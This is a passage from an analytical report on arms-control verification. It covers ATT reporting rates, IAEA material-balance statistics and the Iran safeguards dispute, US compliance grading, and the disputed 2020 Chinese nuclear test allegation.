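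Unlike the licence tables, which describe goods and omit names, these notices give names but don't describe the goods. The January notice also omits the date and country involved in each case. It shows that the State Department acted against a company called Futech, but not what Futech sold or to whom, so nobody outside government can test the decision. A listing also doesn't mean that the company's home state violated a treaty, because the Act sets its own test and the sale may have been lawful where the company is based.

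The missing dates also make it hard to judge how promptly the department reports. In 2015, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department wasn't keeping to the Act's six-month schedule and warned that the delays could hold up sanctions. The two rounds in 2026 came six months apart, which might mean reporting has improved. But a notice issued on time can still concern old transfers, and Congress would need the dates in the underlying reports to know whether a backlog remains.

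### Reporting rates under the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, regulates trade in conventional weapons, from battle tanks to rifles. It is a useful comparison because an independent group, the ATT Monitor, grades the reports that parties to the treaty submit. Each party must report its arms exports and imports for the previous calendar year by 31 May, but may leave out commercially sensitive or national security information (Stimson Center, 2025).

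In the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026), a transcript of the press event, the Monitor's researcher Alexandra Marksteiner says that 40 per cent of parties filed their reports for 2025 on time. By the launch, 61 per cent had filed. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color later misreported the 40 per cent, which it gave as 46 states, as the share of parties that had reported fully.

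The Monitor separately assesses the quality of reports with a test it calls meaningful transparency. To pass, a state must publish its report, break the data down by weapon type, name its trading partners, state whether the figures are authorisations or actual transfers, and give either the number of units or their value. Only 26 parties passed for 2024, and the Monitor hasn't yet applied the test to 2025.

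The reporting rate ranges from 23 to 69 per cent, depending on the definition. Some of the figures below come from Tom Nijs, a policy officer at the ATT Secretariat (Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*). The share with no reports outstanding comes from the Secretariat itself.

| What counts as reporting | Transfers in | Share of parties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed by the deadline | 2025 | 40 or 41% | United Nations; Nijs |
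| Filed by late August 2026 | 2025 | 61% | Nijs |
| Filed by late August 2026 | 2024 | 69% | Nijs |
| Filed on time and published | 2024 | About a third | United Nations |
| Passed the Monitor's transparency test | 2024 | 23% | United Nations |
| Filed every report ever due | All years | 63% | ATT Secretariat |

The drop from 69 to 61 per cent exaggerates the decline, because states have had an extra year to file for 2024. At the equivalent point in 2025, the rate for 2024 was 64 per cent. Nijs puts the rate for 2015 at 87 per cent, but that was 53 of the 61 reports due, compared with 78 of 113 for 2024. More states report now, though their number hasn't grown as fast as the treaty's membership. The fall in quality is harder to discount, since almost half the reports for 2015 passed the transparency test.

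A state with no public report may still have filed one. ABC Color listed China and Brazil among the states that hadn't reported fully, but Marksteiner explained that both had filed reports for 2024 in a part of the treaty's website that only parties can open. About 30 per cent of the reports for 2025 are restricted in the same way.

Arms reporting has one advantage over the dual-use reports, because importers file as well as exporters. If one government reports selling 40 tanks and the buyer reports receiving 30, someone can ask about the other ten. The two sides' reports seldom match, though. The Monitor counted about 500,000 exports of major conventional arms in the public reports for 2024, but only 30,000 imports, mainly because many of the largest importers haven't joined the treaty. The EU's dual-use report has no importers' figures, so it provides no second record for checking whether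 the two fermenters reached the vaccine factory.

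## How nuclear inspectors check declarations and draw conclusions

Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA. Unlike the EU's export report, nuclear safeguards produce a second record, because IAEA inspectors can count and weigh the material themselves. Once a year, the agency draws a conclusion about each state from its own measurements and other information it has.

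### The material balance

Plant operators keep a ledger of the nuclear material that enters and leaves, and the national authority sends reports from these ledgers to the IAEA. About once a year, the operator also takes stock by measuring everything on the site. An inspector can then compare the stock the ledger predicts with the stock the operator found:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

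Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 900 kg, ships 880 kg and finds 133 kg at the end of the year. According to its records, it should have 140 kg, so 7 kg is unaccounted for.

A 7 kg shortfall doesn't have to mean that someone took the material. Plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes, some of it goes out with the waste, and every weighing and chemical analysis has some error. The operator can even find more than the ledger predicts, which makes the figure negative. Most power reactors avoid the problem because their fuel comes in numbered assemblies that an inspector can count. The problem is serious at plants that handle material as powder, liquid or gas.

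### How large a loss the accounts can reveal

The IAEA judges a loss of nuclear material against the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235.

If nothing is missing, measurement errors make the balance vary around zero. If those errors follow a normal distribution, there is a 5 per cent chance that the balance will exceed 1.645σ, where σ is its standard error. An analyst who accepts a 5 per cent false alarm rate must therefore set the alarm at 1.645σ.

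If someone has taken 8 kg, the balance varies around 8 instead. To catch this loss 95 per cent of the time, the analyst needs the alarm to be at least 1.645σ below 8 kg. Both conditions hold only if:

1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ ≤ 8 kg, so σ ≤ 2.43 kg

At that limit, the alarm threshold is 4 kg, so the 7 kg in the example would trigger the alarm. With a standard error of 10 kg, the threshold rises to 16.4 kg and the same 7 kg would not trigger it. A real loss of 8 kg would then do so only if measurement errors added at least 8.4 kg to the apparent loss, which happens about 20 per cent of the time.

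Large plants easily have errors of that size. If the overall error is 1 per cent of throughput, the standard error is 10 kg for a plant that handles a tonne of plutonium a year and 80 kg for one that extracts 8 tonnes a year from spent fuel.

The last column below shows how much a test that raises no alarm should reassure someone who previously thought there was a 10 per cent chance of an 8 kg loss and a 90 per cent chance of no loss.

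| Standard error | Alarm threshold | Chance of detecting an 8 kg loss | Chance of a loss after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.43 kg | 4.0 kg | 95% | 0.6% |
| 5 kg | 8.2 kg | 48% | 5.7% |
| 10 kg | 16.4 kg | 20% | 8.6% |
| 80 kg | 131.6 kg | 6% | 9.9% |

"No indication of diversion" in the accounts is therefore strong evidence at a plant with precise measurements, but almost no evidence at a very large one. At the 80 kg plant, the test detects a real loss barely more often than it gives a false alarm.

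Operators can take stock more often. If the one-tonne plant does so monthly, each balance covers about 83 kg and has a standard error of about 0.8 kg, so a sudden loss of 8 kg would be obvious. But a thief who removed two-thirds of a kilogram each month would avoid triggering the alarm in about 80 per cent of months. Analysts can add the monthly balances together to look for slow losses, but if a miscalibrated instrument errs in the same direction every month, its errors add up too. Testing twelve times a year also produces more false alarms. If the monthly errors are independent, a plant with no missing material will have at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years.

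### Checking the figures behind the balance

All of this assumes that the operator reports its figures honestly. An operator who removes 8 kg can add 8 kg to the reported closing stock, and the balance will still be zero.

Inspectors check a declaration by measuring some of the stock themselves. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium each, and the operator has emptied four. An inspector who wants a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one empty can has to test 52 cans at random. The operator could instead remove the same 8 kg by taking 80 g from every can. Testing any one can would then reveal the theft, but only with an instrument that can reliably detect a 4 per cent shortfall.

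Seals and cameras reduce how much nuclear material inspectors have to measure again. If a seal is intact and the footage has no gaps, inspectors can rely on the last measurement. They call this continuity of knowledge, and if they lose it, they have to establish again how much material is there. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that safeguards work in 2025 involved nearly 1,400 cameras, more than 24,000 verified seals, nearly 1,000 samples and more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

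Environmental sampling can reveal work that the operator never recorded. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories analyse the particles the cloths pick up. The mix of isotopes shows the uranium's enrichment level, so an operator who has declared enrichment to 5 per cent must explain particles at 60 per cent. The explanation may be innocent, since particles can arrive on second-hand equipment.

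Satellite images help analysts decide where to look. They can show that a building has gone up, or that a government demolished one shortly before a visit, but they can't show what happens inside. Inspectors usually have to go in to find that out, and access is easier where an additional protocol is in force.

### Evaluating the state as a whole

For each state, an IAEA team called a state evaluation group combines the accounts, samples, images and other information. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), the group also works out how the state could obtain material for a bomb, whether by diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. The group estimates how long each path would take and classes it as near term (two years or less), medium term (two to five years) or long term (five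 years or more).

These estimates involve a good deal of judgement. To make them more consistent, experts from member states helped the agency define a model secret plant, with standard times for processing one significant quantity. Paths that are short, or that use highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, get higher detection goals and more inspection. The group then chooses which checks to make and how often, and senior managers review the plan.

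By mid-2025, the IAEA had prepared plans under the latest version of this method for 45 states, all of which already had the broader conclusion. It was still adapting the method for states without that conclusion, where the doubts are greater. The expected number of visits stayed the same or fell in almost all of the 45 states. The agency attributes this to better targeting, but it also had to keep the plans within its existing resources, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each factor contributed.

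### What each conclusion leaves open

The agency publishes its conclusions in an annual Safeguards Statement, but a fuller implementation report is confidential. Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news article on the statement for 2025, gives the counts for that year. The EU cited the same figures for the two groups of states with additional protocols, 75 and 63.

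| Position of the state | 2024 | 2025 | Conclusion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and additional protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | Whether something escaped every check |
| The same agreements, evaluation continuing | 61 | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | Whether undeclared material exists |
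| Comprehensive agreement only | 31 | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities | The same, and inspectors have less access to find out |
| Iran | Counted in the row above | 1 | For 2025, a conclusion on part of the declared material | The rest of the declared material, and any undeclared material |
| Original small-quantities protocol | 15 | 11 | None | Whether even declared material remained in peaceful activities |
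| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | 3 | Items under safeguards remained in peaceful activities | Everything else, including weapons programmes |
| The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 5 | 5 | Material at selected facilities remained in peaceful activities or left safeguards as agreed | All other facilities and the weapons themselves |

Iran's separate row for 2025 is an inference from the totals. Sada El-Balad reports conclusions for 179 of 190 states, and the other groups add up to only 178. (The article omits Israel from the group with India and Pakistan, but the total requires a third state there.)

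Even the broader conclusion doesn't prove that a state has no secret programme. A Japan Atomic Energy Agency table of the findings behind each grade shows that, for the 75 states, inspectors found no indication of diverted declared material or of undeclared material or activities. From this, the IAEA concludes that all material remained in peaceful use. The strength of that inference depends on how likely the checks were to find diversion or undeclared activity if it existed, as in the test for missing plutonium.

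States can miss the broader conclusion for reasons they don't control. The EU told the Board that Ukraine missed it again for 2025 because wartime conditions prevented inspectors from verifying some previously declared material. The agency still drew the narrower conclusion for Ukraine and found nothing to suggest a weapons risk.

The states for which the agency draws no conclusion have a different problem, which comes from the small-quantities protocol. This protocol, which the agency standardised in 1974, spares states with little or no nuclear material most of the routine work. But the original text also suspends the state's duty to submit an initial report on its material and the agency's right to verify that report. The Board called this a weakness in 2005 and approved a revised text, but many states kept the old one.

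The agency still drew conclusions for these states for 2023, as the JAEA table shows. It stopped doing so in its statement for 2024, so 15 states that had received a favourable conclusion no longer received one. One of them had an additional protocol in force, which is why the 75 and 61 add up to only 136 of the 137 states with both agreements. The agency had raised its standard, but a reader comparing the two years might think that 15 governments had begun to misbehave. By the end of 2025, the number of these states had fallen to 11 as states amended their protocols.

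### Iran and the finding of non-compliance

For 2024, the agency concluded that declared nuclear material in 31 states had remained in peaceful use. Iran must have been one of them, because it had a comprehensive agreement but neither an additional protocol in force nor a small-quantities protocol, and every such state received this conclusion. In June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The two judgements don't conflict, because the Board was concerned about undeclared material.

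Inspectors found uranium traces at Iranian sites that the government had never declared, and spent years asking where the uranium came from and where it had gone. In its comprehensive report of May 2025 (GOV/2025/25), the IAEA assessed that Iran hadn't given technically credible explanations for Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. It judged that all three had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme until the early 2000s.

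Much of the suspected work was therefore two decades old, but the missing explanations still mattered because the material might still exist. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Board in June that he couldn't give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful until Iran helped resolve these questions. He also pointed to Iran's stock of more than 400 kg of highly enriched uranium, but didn't claim that Iran was building a bomb.

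Inspectors and their director had done the work up to this point, but the decision on non-compliance belonged to the Board, a body of 35 governments. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025) sets out the case that Britain, France, Germany and the United States made for a resolution. They relied heavily on Grossi's statement that he could not rule out nuclear material outside safeguards. On 12 June, the Board adopted their resolution, which treated Iran's repeated failures to cooperate since 2019 as non-compliance.

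The same facts could have led another Board to give Iran more time. Governments' alliances and wider policies on Iran influenced their votes, and the US government also makes its own separate findings on Iran. But these political motives don't cast doubt on the uranium traces, which Iran would have to explain to rebut the inspectors' findings.

### The loss of access

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. On 13 June, Iran's foreign minister wrote to Grossi that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear material. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of this material out of a safeguarded facility, as the IAEA (2025) later told its Board.

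The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation, although Grossi insisted that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement. An arrangement signed in Cairo in September allowed some work to resume. By February 2026, inspectors had visited each undamaged facility at least once, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify*, but they hadn't entered the bombed enrichment plants.

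The agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before the attacks. At 60 per cent, this would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. The agency can't verify that or say how much of the stock survived.

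The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, and says it reminded Iran of this target in July 2025 (IAEA, 2026). It also asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and updated design information for the damaged plants. By November 2026, inspectors had gone 17 months without verifying ten significant quantities of Iran's highly enriched uranium.

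For 2025, the agency concluded that declared material at the facilities unaffected by the June attacks remained in peaceful activities. It drew no conclusion about the material that inspectors couldn't verify at the attacked sites. The material balance had an opening stock but no closing stock, so the agency couldn't calculate whether anything was missing.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities. In June, the agency said its lack of access was both a proliferation concern and a matter of compliance with the safeguards agreement (The Korea Times, 2026). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September. JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* describes this as their only visit since the June 2025 war, which conflicts with the agency's earlier accounts of inspections at undamaged sites.

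On 13 November, Grossi reported that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material, as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors hadn't established that Iran had diverted any material, but they no longer had the evidence to rule it out. Grossi also reported growing concern about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had announced shortly before the first attacks. Inspectors have never seen it and don't know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

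### The return of sanctions and the later referral

UN sanctions returned before the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Under Resolution 2231, in which the Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, a party to the deal could complain that another wasn't keeping its promises. The old sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and they say the sanctions returned at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China reject the procedure as invalid.

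The Board moved more slowly. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's statute, it "shall report" non-compliance to the Security Council, but the statute sets no deadline. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) counts three times that the Board put off reporting Iran. On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3 to make the report, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

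The Council is unlikely to add new sanctions because Russia and China can veto them. Newsroom America reports that the two countries also vetoed the mandate of an expert panel on the Iran sanctions that same month. Britain maintained that the sanctions remained in force. States therefore disagree about whether the sanctions legally exist, and no agreed panel monitors them.

### Iran's objections

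In *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna argued that the absence of evidence of military diversion reaffirmed the peaceful nature of its programme. This would be persuasive if inspectors had been able to look in all the relevant places, but the absence of evidence is much weaker support at sites that Iran hadn't declared and where it hadn't explained the traces of nuclear material.

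Iran's argument about the war is harder to dismiss. In a note published by Mehr News Agency's *ايران* in September 2026, Iran's mission pointed out that the safeguards agreement has no rules for carrying it out in wartime. It also complained that Grossi hadn't condemned the attacks on safeguarded facilities. Grossi had told the Board that such attacks violate international law and that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, but Iran wanted him to condemn the attackers. In November, Iran added that inspections couldn't resume while the United States was threatening further strikes.

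A country under attack can reasonably keep inspectors out of a damaged plant for a time. Its reason for not sending a written account of its uranium is less clear, since that requires no visit. Iran may fear that a document giving the uranium's location would help an enemy target it, and a promise of confidentiality from the agency might not reassure it. But the war can't explain Iran's earlier failure to account for the undeclared sites, on which the Board based its finding before the bombing began.

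The mission also accuses the agency of reopening questions the two sides had already settled, under pressure from Western governments. It blames those governments for the collapse of the Cairo arrangement. Iran ended the arrangement on 20 November 2025, the day the Board adopted another resolution against it. In that resolution, the Board asked for the amount, location, chemical form and enrichment of Iran's uranium. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Britain's ambassador replied to such complaints by saying the sponsors were asking only for what Iran was already required to provide under its agreement. Both sides may be right, since a request can be legally sound and still make cooperation less likely.

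In his November 2026 report, Grossi acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation and proposed that inspectors return gradually. He didn't release Iran from its duty to account for the uranium.

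## How the annual US arms control report grades compliance

In April 2025, two months before the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, the U.S. State Department wrote that Iran was violating its duty to accept safeguards. The department didn't need a vote to reach this judgement, and it took most of its facts from IAEA inspectors. It also grades conduct under agreements that have no inspectorate, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, where it relies much more on US intelligence.

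### What the law requires

Section 2593a of title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Annual Report to Congress*, requires the President to send the report to six congressional committees by 15 April each year. The Secretary of State prepares it and must consult the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Director of National Intelligence must also concur with the report, so a secretary of state who wants a harsher grade than the intelligence supports has to persuade the director. This protection is limited because both officials work for the same president.

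Congress added the other duties over several decades. Since 1999, the report has had to identify "each and every question" about other countries' compliance, in unclassified form as far as practicable. An amendment that year also requires old questions to stay in the report until the parties resolve them, including issues raised as far back as 1995. For each agreement in question, the report must assess any damage to US security and recommend steps to repair it. In 2015 Congress required the intelligence director to submit a substitute report in June if the President misses the April deadline.

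Presidents have often missed the report's deadline. The 2012 edition came out in August and the 2014 edition in July. *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report* (Loftis, 2020) notes that the State Department released only an executive summary in April 2020. The full text followed in June. The next edition came out exactly on time, according to *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021).

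The State Department doesn't seem to have published a 2026 edition by early December 2026, almost eight months after the deadline. The U.S. Code still required the report in September. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno (2026) told senators in March about a large reorganisation of the department's arms control offices, which may have slowed the work. The department may also have sent the committees a report without publishing it. The April 2025 edition is therefore the best available guide to how the department grades compliance.

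### The grades

| Grade | Kind of commitment | What the department has decided | Example from the 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, or "non-compliance" | Legally binding | An act or omission was contrary to the state's obligation | Syria, for failing to declare a reactor |
| Compliance concern | Legally binding | The state may not have complied, but doubt about the facts or the law remains | Iran, under the Biological Weapons Convention |
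| Non-adherence | Political | The state didn't keep the commitment | Armenia, for withholding military data |
| Adherence concern | Political | The state may not have kept it, but doubt remains | China and Russia, on their promises not to test nuclear weapons |
| "Available evidence does not support a conclusion" that a state violated the agreement | Legally binding in the one case where it appears | The evidence doesn't justify a finding of violation | Burma, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

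The department defines the first four grades in the report's introduction but doesn't define the wording it uses for Burma. That wording doesn't clear the country, since the department repeats the old concerns about Burma's past nuclear work in the same entry. The department therefore uses "concern" both as a formal grade and to describe unease it expresses alongside another grade.

The department also doesn't state a standard of proof, so when it finds a violation, a reader can't tell whether officials were 70 or 99 per cent sure. Suspicions about what a state might do later don't count as findings.

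Each grade applies to a particular obligation, so one country can receive several. In Iran's nuclear entry, for example, the department found a violation of Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires Iran to accept safeguards. It cited inadequate answers about two undeclared sites, a discrepancy in the accounts of uranium from old metal experiments, and missing design information. The finding didn't rest on Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, though that was probably the most alarming fact in the entry. The department assessed that Iran wasn't making a bomb, and found no violation of Article II, which forbids it to make one.

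A severe grade can also reflect how easy a breach is to observe. Under the Vienna Document, a political agreement among European, Central Asian and North American states, governments exchange data on their armed forces every December. Uzbekistan last submitted its data in February 2003. The Kyrgyz Republic hosted three exercises with its allies in September 2024 without notifying anyone, although the alliance announced them in press releases. Both countries received a firm finding of non-adherence, because failing to send a required document is the breach. For China, the report raised only a concern about possible nuclear testing, which would matter far more but is much harder to establish. Counting firm findings is therefore a poor way to rank countries by the danger they pose.

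### The four-part entry

Most country entries have the same four parts: the finding, which gives the grade; a description of what the state did; an analysis of those facts under the text of the agreement; and efforts to resolve the matter and next steps.

In its entry on Syria's nuclear program, the department finds a continuing violation of Article III. The conduct section covers Syria's failure to declare a reactor at al-Kibar, which was destroyed in 2007. In the analysis, the department explains that Syria's safeguards agreement required it to declare nuclear facilities and answer the IAEA's questions. Under efforts, it describes a visit to Damascus by the IAEA's director and samples that inspectors took at related sites in 2024. It lists no new conduct for that year. Syria stays in the report because nobody has resolved the question, and the fall of its government in December 2024 didn't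 change the grade.

This layout lets a reader tell disputes about facts from disputes about interpretation. Syria, for example, could challenge the finding by denying that the building was a reactor, which is an argument about conduct, or by denying that it had to declare the building, which is an argument about law.

The last part can be informative even when nothing has been resolved. In the 2021 edition, the department recorded that Chinese officials had failed to join a video meeting about biological weapons, citing unspecified technical problems. The Washington Times (2021) reported that this was the first time in four years China had refused such a meeting. The refusal helps explain why the grade stays the same from year to year, though it doesn't confirm the suspicion.

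### Russia, Iran and China under the biological convention

The department considers similar sorts of evidence for all three countries in 2025, but reaches different grades.

| | Russia | Iran | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade on present activities (Article I) | Violation | Compliance concern | Compliance concern |
| Grade on destroying an old programme (Article II) | Violation | None | Insufficient information to determine |
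| Conduct described in public | Renovation of a military institute that once worked on viruses as weapons | Toxin research, and work at military-linked universities on bioregulators, substances that control body functions | Military research on marine toxins; two old production sites that China never declared |
| Yearly returns under the convention | Submitted, with "nothing new to declare" on biological defence | Only two since 2011, both incomplete | Submitted every year since 1989 |
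| Main gap in the department's knowledge | None stated | Whether leaders ordered officials to keep a weapons option open | What happened to the old programme |
| Contact in 2024 | No talks | No talks | US criticism at a chemical weapons conference |

Article I forbids a state to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It doesn't mention research. A military laboratory may study a toxin to treat soldiers exposed to it, and its early experiments could look much like those of a weapons laboratory. The department therefore needs evidence of purpose. It defines a state biological warfare programme as a leadership-approved effort to obtain agents for use or potential use as weapons.

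The department believes it has that evidence for Russia. It assesses that Russia absorbed the Soviet weapons programme instead of dismantling it, and that the programme has continued. The conduct the department describes in public wouldn't establish this on its own. The 48th Central Scientific Research Institute at Sergiyev Posad has had renovations costing millions of dollars, but a government might also renovate a purely defensive laboratory. The finding depends on the programme having continued, and the evidence for that is mostly secret.

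The evidence on Iran doesn't link its research to a decision to make weapons. The department assesses that Iran still intends to work on agents for offensive purposes and could turn legitimate research into production if its leaders demanded it. But the department doesn't know whether the leaders have told anyone to preserve that ability, and it says it struggles to distinguish Iran's permitted work from prohibited work. A reliable document ordering scientists to prepare an agent for weapons would probably lead to a finding of violation. Detailed yearly returns could move the finding toward compliance, and the department says they might help.

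China's entry raises two questions. The first is about recent toxin research, which has possible weapons uses. That is enough for a concern but doesn't establish the research's purpose. The second, older question is about Article II, which requires parties to destroy their biological weapons or divert them to peaceful use. The department assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. China joined the convention in 1984, so if that assessment is right, it kept a forbidden programme for several years as a party. The department can't tell whether China later eliminated the programme, so its present finding is more cautious than the one for Russia, which it found in violation of the same article because it believes Russia's programme survived.

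China rejects the premise, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) says the country has consistently stood for the complete prohibition and destruction of weapons of mass destruction. An account of what happened at the two old sites, in Beijing and Lingbao, would be more useful than a general denial, because others could check it against records and former employees' recollections.

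A country that files regularly can still get a bad grade. Russia files every year and is found in violation. North Korea, also found in violation, submitted one return in 1990 with nothing to report and has sent none since. The returns matter mainly when the department can check their contents against other information it has.

Press coverage can miss these distinctions. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that Russia, North Korea and Iran were doing research that raised concerns, although the department had found Russia and North Korea in violation. The newspaper also reported that China's military was using artificial intelligence in its toxin work, while the department had written only that China was probably capable of using public AI tools for such purposes.

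Grades can also change without a public explanation. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019), the department could not yet conclude from its information that Russia was in violation. By 2021 it had concluded that Russia maintained an offensive programme and was violating both articles, a finding that senators later quoted in a bill before the U.S. Congress. The 2025 entry doesn't identify what justified the change. The department might have received new intelligence, or officials might have required less proof.

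A violation finding, even if correct, doesn't establish how useful the weapons would be. In a 2025 article summarised by the Center for Global Security Research (2026), Glenn Cross and Seth Carus acknowledge the US findings on all four countries but consider fears of a biological arms race overstated. States have struggled to find effective military uses for biological weapons. That view is compatible with a finding that a programme exists, since a government can break the convention by developing a weapon that doesn't work well.

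### How the United States grades itself

The report's first part, in which the department finds the United States compliant, doesn't follow the four-part format. The department goes through the agreements one by one. Under the New START nuclear treaty, the United States withheld data from Russia, which the department counts as a lawful response to Russian violations.

The statute requires the report to list substantive questions raised about US conduct and any corrective action. The public version lists no such questions. The department writes that when another country formally raises a "legitimate" concern, the United States reviews the matter "to confirm" that it complied. That wording lets the US government decide which complaints are legitimate and assumes the review will find compliance. Foreign readers would learn more from an entry that named a complaint, described the disputed conduct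 and explained why it was lawful.

### The alleged Chinese nuclear test

A claim US officials made in February 2026 tests the whole method. On 6 February, DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. No US official had made such a direct accusation before (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

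Earlier editions had not found a breach. In August 2019 the department wrote that China had probably carried out several weapons-related "tests or experiments" in 2018. The 2020 edition raised concerns about China's adherence, citing heavy excavation at the Lop Nur test site, possible preparations to operate it all year round, chambers for containing explosions, and gaps in the data from Chinese monitoring stations. That edition couldn't have covered the alleged test of 22 June 2020, because The Washington Times (2020) reported on its full text the next day.

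The April 2025 edition could have identified a new issue about testing, but its unclassified text did not. It repeated that the United States was concerned about China and Russia because neither was open about its activities. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* adds that a Pentagon report on China in December 2025 didn't mention such testing either.

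#### The seismic evidence

Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, added on 17 February that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a signal of about magnitude 2.75 from near Lop Nur. The signal would correspond to a nuclear yield of about 10 tons if the explosion was in direct contact with hard rock, according to Ford (2026), in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*.

US officials say that China hid its testing by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity. Much of the energy then raises the gas pressure in the cavity, and less of it shakes the surrounding rock. A National Academies study in 2012 put the reduction in apparent yield at a factor of 20 to 40 in rock, and up to 70 in one test in a salt dome. Lop Nur is mostly granite and other rock, so the lower range is the better guide:

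10 tons × 20 = 200 tons, and 10 tons × 40 = 400 tons

The same small signal could therefore come from a 10-ton explosion without a cavity, a test of several hundred tons inside one, or an earthquake.

The organisation that runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network first said that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. Its head, Robert Floyd, said on 17 February that it had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart. The network can reliably detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far below that level. Floyd said that nobody could assess their cause with confidence from this data alone.

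NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, detected a signal from the Lop Nur region at the alleged time but couldn't determine its exact location. The signal's compressional waves, which push and pull the ground along their path, were strong compared with its shear waves, which move the ground sideways. Explosions often produce this pattern, but earthquakes can too, and the two are especially hard to tell apart with data from only one good station. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

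China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Space War later reported that China had also called the claims "outright lies". President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would start testing on an equal basis with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before he accused China. Yeaw has since argued that the suspected tests justify American preparations, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. The US government therefore had a political reason to publicise the claim, whether or not it was true.

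China also had a plausible reason to test. According to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), it carried out 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996, about half of them in the atmosphere, so its weapons designers have relatively little data. This motive makes the allegation easier to believe but doesn't help identify a seismic signal.

Christopher Ford, who once held DiNanno's job and helped prepare the 2020 edition, finds the claim highly credible. He reasons that officials could have known about planned yields only from intelligence, since a seismometer records nothing before an explosion. He also writes that he and his colleagues had permission to release only the wording published in 2020, and that they pointed readers to a classified annex. Ford knows the process well, but he isn't neutral, because he has argued for years that the United States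 should allow itself small tests.

#### What grade the claim would earn

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, and neither China nor the United States has ratified it. The department grades Chinese testing against China's voluntary moratorium, which is a political commitment. If the department accepted the February claim in full, it would change China's grade from an adherence concern to non-adherence, because it would have concluded that a nuclear explosion took place.

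There is also a legal question about whether a testing moratorium allows very small experiments. The United States, Britain and France say that their moratoria follow a "zero yield" standard, which rules out any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. The Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) notes that this would prohibit even a hydronuclear experiment, in which the nuclear material releases only a little energy. In 2019 the head of US military intelligence complained that China and Russia had weakened a joint statement meant to affirm this standard. China might therefore argue that its moratorium allows tiny releases of energy, but it couldn't reasonably argue that it allows an explosion of 300 tons.

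The public seismic evidence would support a concern, but not a firm finding of non-adherence, because it is consistent with a test but does little to rule out an earthquake. Anyone who accepts a firm finding has to trust intelligence that the US government hasn't published.

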